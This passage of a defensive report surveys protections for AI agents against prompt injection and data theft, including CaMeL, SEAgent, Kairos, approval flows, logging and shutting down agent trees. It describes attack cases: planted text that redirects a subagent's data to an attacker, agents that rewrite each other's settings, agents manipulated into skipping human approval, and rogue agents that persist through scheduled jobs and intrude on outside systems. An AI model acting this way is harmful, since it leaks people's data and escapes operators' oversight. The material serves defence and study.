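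Firms also need a safe way to loosen labels that have become too strict. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as an open problem.

### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses labels too, but it also prevents the model that plans the work from ever reading untrusted data. It builds on a design with two models that Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

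1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and gives it to a second model that has no tools.
3. The second model returns an address, and the interpreter records that this address came from the email.
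4. Before it sends the reminder, the interpreter checks the user's policy. It might send to known addresses without asking, and ask the user about any others.

The planning model finished writing the program before anything opened the email, so text in the email cannot add a step to it. The text can still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had this weakness, and CaMeL is meant to fix it by recording where each value came from.

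The fix depends on someone having written the right policy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. The attacker had added text to that message to substitute another ID. CaMeL followed its plan exactly and gave the attacker access. A policy that allowed access only for known family members would have prevented this.

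False data can be harder to stop than false instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), 23.1% of attacks that planted false data succeeded against CaMeL with ordinary policies, but none succeeded against its strict mode.

The strict mode also covers leaks through an agent's choices. For example, a program might post "yes" in public if a contract is worth more than €10,000 and "no" if it isn't. Anyone who reads the post learns something about the contract's value. But neither word is copied from the contract, so a label that only follows copied data would leave both words public. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that such labels are not enough for every plan. The strict mode labels the post according to the condition that produced it.

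FIDES deliberately does not prevent leaks through an agent's choices. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing them would in practice mean forbidding almost any public action after an agent has read a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) responds that such leaks can be efficient, and develops a stronger guarantee that covers them.

### What CaMeL costs

Some tasks are impossible to plan without seeing the data. If Anna asks her assistant to do everything on her to-do list, the planning model has to read the list before it can write the program, which CaMeL does not allow.

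*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's software for the comparison, which may have caused it to fail some tasks.

Newer models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks for groups of agents. Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because an agent discovered partway through a task that it needed a step that wasn't in its program.

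AgentDojo may also make defences look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on harder tasks where the agent has to adapt as it works. With the best defence, agents completed about 80% of the AgentDojo tasks but only 53% of the harder ones.

Other researchers have extended CaMeL, which applies its policies at each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), for example, adds a way to verify a plan before it runs.

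### CaMeL with several agents

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the request comes from the user. A subagent's request comes from its parent, which may have put a stranger's text into it. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed what can go wrong with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL:

1. The user asks for a summary of all job applicants, to go to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted text in the database that asks for the data to go to an outside email address.
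2. The database agent returns the records, including the planted text. Its plan does not change.
3. The orchestrator's program inserts a summary of the records into its request to the notification agent. The orchestrator's plan does not change either.
4. The notification agent's planning model reads the whole request as if its user had written it. It writes a program that sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to the attacker.

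The researchers call this *boundary laundering*. They also prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable if at least one tool returns untrusted data, meaning that for some user request, outside text can change an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can pass tool results on in their requests, as most orchestrators routinely do.

Separate copies of CaMeL still block some attacks. The OMNI-LEAK attack failed in all five trials because it required the database agent to make a query that was not in the agent's plan.

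When an agent sends a request to a subagent, multi-CaMeL splits it into instructions, which the subagent's planning model reads, and data, which that model can refer to by name but cannot see. The interpreter rejects any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output. The data keeps its labels when it moves to another agent.

The researchers tested multi-CaMeL on AgentDojo tasks that they had divided among several agents, with 949 attacks per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successful attacks without a defence were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The test is therefore better evidence about the mechanism than about how much protection it adds to a current model. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered scores by only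 3.2 points more than separate copies did, and by 0.85 points more for the two strongest models.

The researchers ran these tests without any policies on where data may go. The tests showed that a stranger's text could not add steps to an agent's plan, but they did not rule out a secret reaching the wrong person through a step already in the plan. Multi-CaMeL also covers only agents that work in a hierarchy. Agents that exchange messages as equals or share a memory would need a different version, which nobody has yet proved secure.

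### SEAgent: rules about paths

Ji and colleagues published their own framework, SEAgent, in January 2026. It uses *mandatory access control*, in which the system enforces central rules that an agent cannot change. A person or a model labels each tool, agent and database once, rather than labeling each piece of data. The labels cover, for example, whether the component returns personal data, whether anyone has verified it and how much harm it could do.

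While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for every message and tool call. Before each new tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule forbids any path from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data to the tool that sends email. Another, aimed at confused deputies, forbids any path from an unverified agent to a tool that could do more than minor harm, however many other agents lie in between.

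The email rule would catch Anna's reader and sender if her mailbox has the right label. It would also stop her from sending a supplier its own contract, since it applies to every recipient. A firm can write more specific rules that check the address.

SEAgent allows anything that no rule forbids. The published rules cover email and tools that change something or run programs. A tool that only fetches web pages would probably count as harmless reading, so an agent could leak a secret by requesting a web address that contains it, without breaking any of these rules. The firm could add a rule against this, but only if someone foresaw the problem.

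On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39% to zero. In a test of everyday tasks, it made the correct tool call 68% of the time, compared with 73% for an agent with no protection. Both tests used single agents. The researchers demonstrated the defence on only one case with a group of agents, in which a malicious browser agent told another agent to unlock a door and SEAgent blocked the attempt. They also ran a larger test with groups of agents, but switched the rules off because the tools were simulated, so it is unclear how often the rules would block legitimate work between agents.

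### Isolation

All these systems control what an agent does through its declared tools, but an agent that can write and run its own program may be able to contact a server without those tools. *Isolation* addresses this by running the agent, its tools and every program it starts inside a closed environment, where software at the boundary checks everything that goes out.

*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs a coding agent inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer whose only outside connections are ones the researchers control. A written policy settles most cases immediately. When the policy does not cover a file change or network request, the software can often hold it and let the agent continue as if it had gone through. Another model or a person decides later whether to allow it, when there is more evidence.

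In the paper's example, an agent follows a stranger's setup guide and adds a small script to a code project. The script might be harmless, so the software holds the change. The agent's next save runs the script inside the virtual machine, where it tries to send the user's login key to an outside server. The policy blocks the request, and the deciding model then discards the script.

Kairos reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%. It completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as an unprotected agent (82.7%). When the researchers made Kairos refuse everything the policy did not clearly allow, the attack success rate stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. About half of the tasks Kairos completes therefore depend on the judgement of the model that decides unclear cases. That model also reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to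 trick it.

For most agents, isolation has one large exception, the connection to the company that runs the model. Hempel and colleagues treat this connection as part of the closed environment and assume that the company does not cooperate with the attacker. They also assume that an agent does not disguise data to hide where it came from, but a malicious agent might well do that. The software would still check the agent's requests but might not detect the stolen data in them.

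### Lists of permitted destinations

A simpler limit is a list of permitted destinations, with everything else blocked. A list that contains only the firm's own servers and a few well-known sites stops an agent from sending a password directly to an attacker's server. The list has to apply to the whole network connection. If it applies only to the agent's tools, a program the agent writes can bypass it.

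Stolen data can still leave through a permitted site, because many sites publish what their users send them. If the list includes GitHub so that an agent can download code, the agent may also be able to post on a public GitHub page. The developers' agents that published internal screenshots did this with no attacker involved. A permitted site can also pass data on, as Microsoft's search engine did in one of the Copilot leaks.

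*DelegateGuard* includes a short proof that no list can solve this. Suppose the software decides whether to allow a message based on its sender, purpose, labels and destination, but ignores its content and length. If it allows an honest comment on a public page, it must also allow a comment that matches it on those four points but contains a secret, because it cannot tell the two apart.

The researchers tested 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's existing permissions. Eighteen leaked data with no defence, and three leaked data with DelegateGuard. All three used a public comment on a code review, which was a permitted destination for that kind of data. A filter that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages because they were supposed to contain confidential data. The researchers conclude that public destinations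 need checks on content as well as permissions.

### What can still get out

**Covert channels.** An agent that may send only harmless messages can still leak a little information through the timing, length and wording of each one. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes to send requests at fixed times, pad messages to a standard size and restrict sensitive replies to templates. It acknowledges that these measures slow covert channels but don't eliminate them. Lampson had suggested limiting the channels' capacity as a less demanding alternative for customers who could accept some leakage.

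A slow channel is little use for stealing a customer database, but it can leak a very short secret. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a capable agent can use a single bit to leak the most damaging fact available, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis. The argument is theoretical, and it requires that the sender and receiver both know what the bit means. A prompt injection could meet that requirement by telling the agent which question to answer and how to signal the result.

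**Wrong labels and permissions.** The software enforces its settings even when they are wrong. With correct settings, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks in one test. When the researchers added one outside address to the permitted destinations, as someone might do for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded. Some other mistakes were safe but disruptive, such as one wrong label that blocked all 45 legitimate actions. A firm would notice the blocked actions within minutes but might never notice the extra address.

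**Users who approve a harmful release.** Strict rules block some legitimate work, so most of these systems let a person make exceptions. Microsoft's red team has shown that people stop reading approval requests when they get too many, and Willison is nervous about relying on users to think about security policies. SEAgent offers to always allow a pattern the user has approved, so one careless approval can become a permanent rule.

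Suppose an attacker writes to Anna from an address that differs from her supplier's by one letter and asks for the latest contract. Her assistant finds the contract, sees that the recipient is not on the list of permitted readers and asks her whether to send it. If Anna doesn't notice the wrong letter and approves, the software will record the release as authorised.

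## Finding, approving and shutting down agents

Permission lists and data labels protect a firm only from agents whose software enforces them. If Anna's colleague runs his own agent on a work laptop, no label stays attached to the price list it reads. To manage that agent, the firm has to find it, give it an identity and an owner, check its components, record its actions, and be able to stop it and every agent it has created.

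### Finding the agents

Kristin Lowery of the security company Optiv says many organisations have no reliable list of where their agents run, which identities they use or what data they can reach, according to *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026). Consultants like Lowery observe many firms directly, but they also sell help with the problem, and the article gives no figures.

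A firm can look for agents in several places, each of which misses some of them:

| Where to look | What it can reveal | Which agents escape |
|---|---|---|
| Programs on the firm's computers | Installed agents such as OpenClaw, even idle ones | Agents on personal devices or in another company's cloud |
| Network traffic | Connections to companies that run models | Agents that run a model locally or use a home connection |
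| Access records at mail servers and other services | Agents with their own credentials | Agents that use an employee's login |
| Creation records in agent frameworks | Subagents, including finished ones | Subagents in frameworks the firm doesn't know about |

A short-lived subagent with an employee's login can escape the first three. If a coding agent on a developer's laptop creates a subagent that runs for 90 seconds, the subagent may run inside its parent's program, so a scan of the laptop finds only the parent. Its network traffic looks like the parent's, and the services it contacts record the developer's name. Even a scan that could recognise the subagent would probably miss it. A scan that took one snapshot an hour would have a 2.5% chance of catching it (90 ÷ 3,600 seconds). The framework that creates the subagents therefore has to record each one at creation and send the record to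 a central register.

Local agents make such a register hard to maintain, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### An identity and an owner

NIST recommends giving every agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. DataRobot, which sells software for running agents, says in *What a first-class agent identity actually is* that borrowing an employee's key has the same drawback as sharing a parent agent's key, because replacing it also disrupts the employee's work.

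An identity shows which agent acted, but each agent also needs an owner who is responsible for it and has the authority to stop it. When the owner leaves, somebody else has to take over, which nobody did in hoop.dev's example of the departed contractor. A register of agents connected to the firm's personnel records could have suspended his coding agent on his last day.

Existing standards cover part of this work. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), suggests SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across different systems. DataRobot's *Identity as a lifecycle, not a setting* points to another standard, OpenID Provider Commands, which has separate commands to activate, suspend, revoke and delete an identity. Suspension is useful when an administrator finds an unknown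 agent and can't tell whether a system such as payroll depends on it, because the administrator can restore the agent if someone reports a problem.

A subagent can automatically take the same human owner as the agent that created it, as long as the register records which agent that was.

### Checking the components

Microsoft recommends keeping a parts list for every agent in use, covering its code, tool servers, prompt templates and tool descriptions. When a skill is reported to be malicious, a firm can use these lists to find which agents have it.

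A *digital signature* helps establish where a component came from. The publisher computes it from the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed since. The signature doesn't show that the file is harmless. *Pinning* keeps an agent on one exact version of a component until someone approves a change. Software can enforce this with a *hash*, a short value computed from the file that changes if the file does.

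Some of the earlier cases show how much these checks could have done:

| Case | Require the publisher's signature | Pin an approved version |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered Cline release | Blocks it, because it lacked the usual signed record of origin | Keeps existing users on the previous version |
| postmark-mcp | Blocks it, if the check requires the real company's key | Protects users who pinned one of the clean versions |
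| Changed tool description in the finance department | No help if the attacker can sign for the service | Holds back the new description until someone approves it |
| Model trained to steal | No help if its maker signed it | No help |

The software has to compare a tool's description with the pinned version every time it fetches the description, because a description can become malicious after installation, as in the Deadbugz campaign. Pinning also doesn't stop the owner of an outside server from changing the code there while leaving the description the same. And pinning delays security updates, so a firm that takes months to approve them may be worse off than one that doesn't pin.

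Agents themselves can change approved components. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes an attack that the researcher Johann Rehberger identified on coding agents that share a project. A prompt injection makes Copilot edit Claude's settings file, and the next time someone uses Claude, it runs the attacker's code. Claude could then change Copilot's settings. Each agent's settings therefore have to be stored where the other agents can't edit them.

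Agents also need a way to verify each other. Microsoft recommends issuing each one a cryptographic credential when it is created and rejecting any role it claims but can't prove. Anna's archive agent would then check a signature before releasing a contract, and would refuse an impostor that only used the name of the finance director's assistant.

Verifying an agent's identity does not help if the agent itself is malicious. Kolhe describes a Unit 42 demonstration in which a financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for market news. The research assistant hid instructions in its answer that led the financial assistant to buy ten shares without authorisation. The user saw only the news summary.

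### Limits on creating agents

A framework can check a request to create a subagent in the same way as any other tool request. For Anna's orchestrator, the rules might be:

- Only the orchestrator may create subagents.
- It may create at most 20 per task, with no more than five running at once.
- Each subagent must use one of three approved definitions, for sorting invoices, searching mail or drafting replies.
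- Each subagent stops after 15 minutes, or earlier if the orchestrator stops.
- A person must agree before any subagent gets permission to send mail outside the firm.

An approved definition fixes a subagent's tools, standing instructions and model, and the orchestrator's model writes only the task. A hostile email could still influence that task, but it couldn't give a subagent that sorts invoices the ability to send mail. The definitions need the same protection as other settings, because an attacker who can edit a definition can compromise every agent made from it.

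Limits on depth and on the number of children work together. If each agent can have b children and the tree can have d levels of subagents, the maximum number of subagents is

N = b + b² + … + bᵈ

Reducing OpenClaw's default depth from five levels to two cuts the maximum number of subagents from 3,905 to 30. Keeping five levels but allowing only two children per agent cuts it to 62.

Those formulas count only agents that exist at the same time. If subagents finish in two minutes and the orchestrator replaces them immediately, a limit of five at once still allows 150 an hour, so Anna's rules also cap the total number of subagents for the task. The cap has to cover the whole tree, because a limit of 20 per agent would allow 420 subagents on two levels.

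These limits make a tree easier to supervise and clean up, but they can't prevent theft by themselves, since a single subagent can send a contract outside the firm. Restricting what subagents can leave behind also helps. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends single-use infrastructure for agents. If a firm discards the machine after each task, any hostile notes or scheduled jobs on it disappear too.

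### When a person must agree

Human approval failed more consistently than any other control in Microsoft's 2026 red-team review. It can fail for several reasons, and the proposed fixes address different ones.

One reason is the number of requests. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which thieves send repeated login requests to someone's phone until the person approves one. Microsoft suggests basing approval on how much damage an action could do and how easily it could be undone. Anna's assistant could then save a draft without asking, but would need approval to email a new address outside the firm. Nobody can reliably take back data once it has left, so even a small message to a stranger may need approval.

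The wording of a request can also mislead. A compromised model that describes its own action may call a theft "sending the supplier the requested document". OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, warns about this in its list for AI agents and reports that "confident, polished explanations" had led people to approve harmful actions (OWASP, 2025). To fix this, ordinary software should build the request from the actual tool call and show the recipient's full address, the attachment and any other text that would go out. It could also add that Anna has never written to this address, and that it differs by one letter from her supplier's.

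This would have helped in the Cursor experiment, where the approval window hid the stolen key, but not against postmark-mcp, which added its extra recipient after the tool call.

In some systems, the model controls when a person is asked to approve an action, so an attacker can try to manipulate it into skipping that step. Microsoft's red team carried out several attacks in which outside text led an agent to cause serious harm, such as data theft, with no human involvement after someone had started the agent. A fixed rule in the software would trigger the approval request every time, whatever the model's output.

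An attacker can also divide a theft into steps that look harmless. An agent might copy a contract to a project folder and later share the folder with an outside partner. Microsoft recommends breaking a combined action into its parts before asking for approval, so that the person can see each one. Here the steps are already separate, so the person who approves the sharing would also need to know that the contract is now in the folder.

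Kolhe, who works for Okta, recommends asking for the user's approval through a channel that the agent can't reach, such as a notification on a phone. Otherwise an agent that controls the user's browser might be able to click "approve" itself. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task, and NIST warns that an agent could use this to request a password. Requesting sensitive information this way goes against the protocol's advice.

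NIST also mentions a proposal for an approved "flight plan" for the agent's actions. Anna might approve a plan to read the invoices, fill in a spreadsheet and send it to her accountant, and the software would ask for her approval again only if the agent departed from the plan. This suits routine work better than tasks where the agent discovers the next step as it goes.

Microsoft reports no test of its repairs. In Muruaga's experiment, agents completed more tasks when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, but a simulation can't show how carefully a busy employee would read the requests. There is still a good case for keeping approval for a few important actions. If the rules allow Anna's assistant to send contracts to suppliers, perhaps only a person can notice that a supplier's request makes no business sense.

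### Recording what agents do

A useful record of an action includes the agent's identifier, its parent agent, the person it worked for, the tool call and the destination of any data. In AppOmni's test, such a record would have shown that an agent copied the protected ticket on behalf of another agent, which had just read a ticket from a low-level user.

An attacker may try to change the log. One protection is to include in each entry's hash the hash of the entry before it:

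hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and H is the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log could recompute every hash, so the firm also has to copy the latest hash regularly to a system that the agents can't change.

Booth and colleagues ask how agents can record both their actions and their intent in a way that others can verify. The framework can record actions directly, but a model's account of its intent is just more model output and may be false. For example, Anna's assistant could have recorded "summarising the morning's mail" while it sent the contract.

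Detailed logs can contain documents and passwords, which makes them another target for theft. NIST notes that people often leave credentials unprotected in logs. For many investigations, logging a document's name, label and hash would be enough.

Someone also has to notice the warning signs. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems, and that one of them had gone undetected for months. In the AISI incident, it took about three days for the alarm to be raised and about an hour to complete the shutdown, so faster detection would have helped far more than a faster shutdown.

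### Shutting down a whole tree

Suppose an administrator discovers at 10:00 that Anna's orchestrator is following a stranger's instructions, and cancels its credential. The orchestrator has created two subagents, and one of them has created another. Cancelling the credential affects each of them differently:

| Agent | Created by | Access | After 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Anna | Token from Anna's login | Loses access |
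| Mail reader | Orchestrator | Token that depends on the orchestrator's | Loses access at its next request |
| Invoice sorter | Orchestrator | Separate token, valid until 10:10 | Keeps access for ten minutes |
| Report writer | Invoice sorter | Permanent key to the accounting system, found in a settings file | Keeps access |
| Nightly checker | A job that the report writer scheduled | The same permanent key | Starts at 2:00 the next morning |

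Cancelling the root's credential stops only two of the agents immediately. Ending the orchestrator's process might stop the other running agents too, if the framework links them, but it would leave the scheduled job in place. Even a complete list of running agents would omit the nightly checker, because it does not exist yet.

The administrator therefore has to deal with the whole tree, in an order that prevents it from growing again:

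1. Prevent every agent in the tree from creating agents or scheduling jobs. Otherwise, one of them could create another just after the administrator has made the list.
2. Block outgoing traffic from the machines the agents use. This limits the loss while the slower work continues.
3. Save the logs and the agents' memory files as evidence.
4. Find all the descendants in the creation records, together with every credential they have used and every job they have scheduled.
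5. Cancel the credentials, end the processes and delete the jobs.
6. Watch for attempts to use the cancelled credentials, and restart the work only once there are none.

The permanent key may be the hardest part of the shutdown. If the payroll program also uses it, the administrator must either interrupt payroll or leave the thief with access. Giving the agent and the payroll program separate credentials avoids this problem.

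The administrator also needs to be able to stop any agent directly, without the cooperation of that agent or its parent. Cai and colleagues' termination rule lets only a parent or the root agent stop a subagent. This protects subagents from each other, but a compromised orchestrator could ignore a request to stop its children. Direct shutdown works only on systems the firm controls. If an agent has passed the contract to another company's agent, the administrator can only ask that company to delete its copy.

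NIST, NSA and CISA recommend preparing for this by restricting how agents can persist, building ways to block or terminate them quickly, and running drills. A good drill would use fake documents and a tree of agents like Anna's, with an independent key and a job scheduled for the next morning. If every agent in the test tree depended on the root's token, the drill wouldn't show that cancelling the token can leave other agents running.

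### Guidance in late 2026

OWASP's list of ten risks for agentic applications, published in December 2025, includes false messages between agents, failures that spread from one system to another, misplaced human trust and rogue agents. According to a summary by the security company Aikido, the recommended measures against misplaced trust include mandatory confirmation of sensitive actions and logs that nobody can alter. The measures against rogue agents include strict governance, sandboxing, behaviour monitoring and kill switches.

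In Aikido's summary, a rogue agent is a compromised or misaligned one that appears legitimate. One example is an agent that keeps sending out data after a single prompt injection. A harmless agent that an employee installed without approval would not count as rogue, so a firm that looks only for rogue behaviour could miss it.

NIST's project on agent identity is at an earlier stage. The February 2026 paper by Booth and colleagues consists mainly of questions about identification, delegation, logging and the withdrawal of access. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on 10 November, says the paper received more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as planned. The project will initially leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it won't address agents like those in the espionage campaign that Anthropic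 reported.

Some related work is further along. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens in September, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out design principles in October. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, which was open for comment until 18 December. The IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, was still discussing how to identify agents and trace delegation on 1 December, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026).

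The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is more concrete but voluntary, and it is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction from its operator or an attacker. The theft of Anna's contract would not count, because a prompt injection caused it, but many of the same controls would help.

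Researchers have measured how well permission boundaries and data-flow controls prevent simulated thefts. The effect of agent inventories, assigned owners and kill switches on data loss is harder to measure, partly because they work by making other controls possible. Microsoft's review and NIST's post on identity recommend such measures but report no test of that effect.
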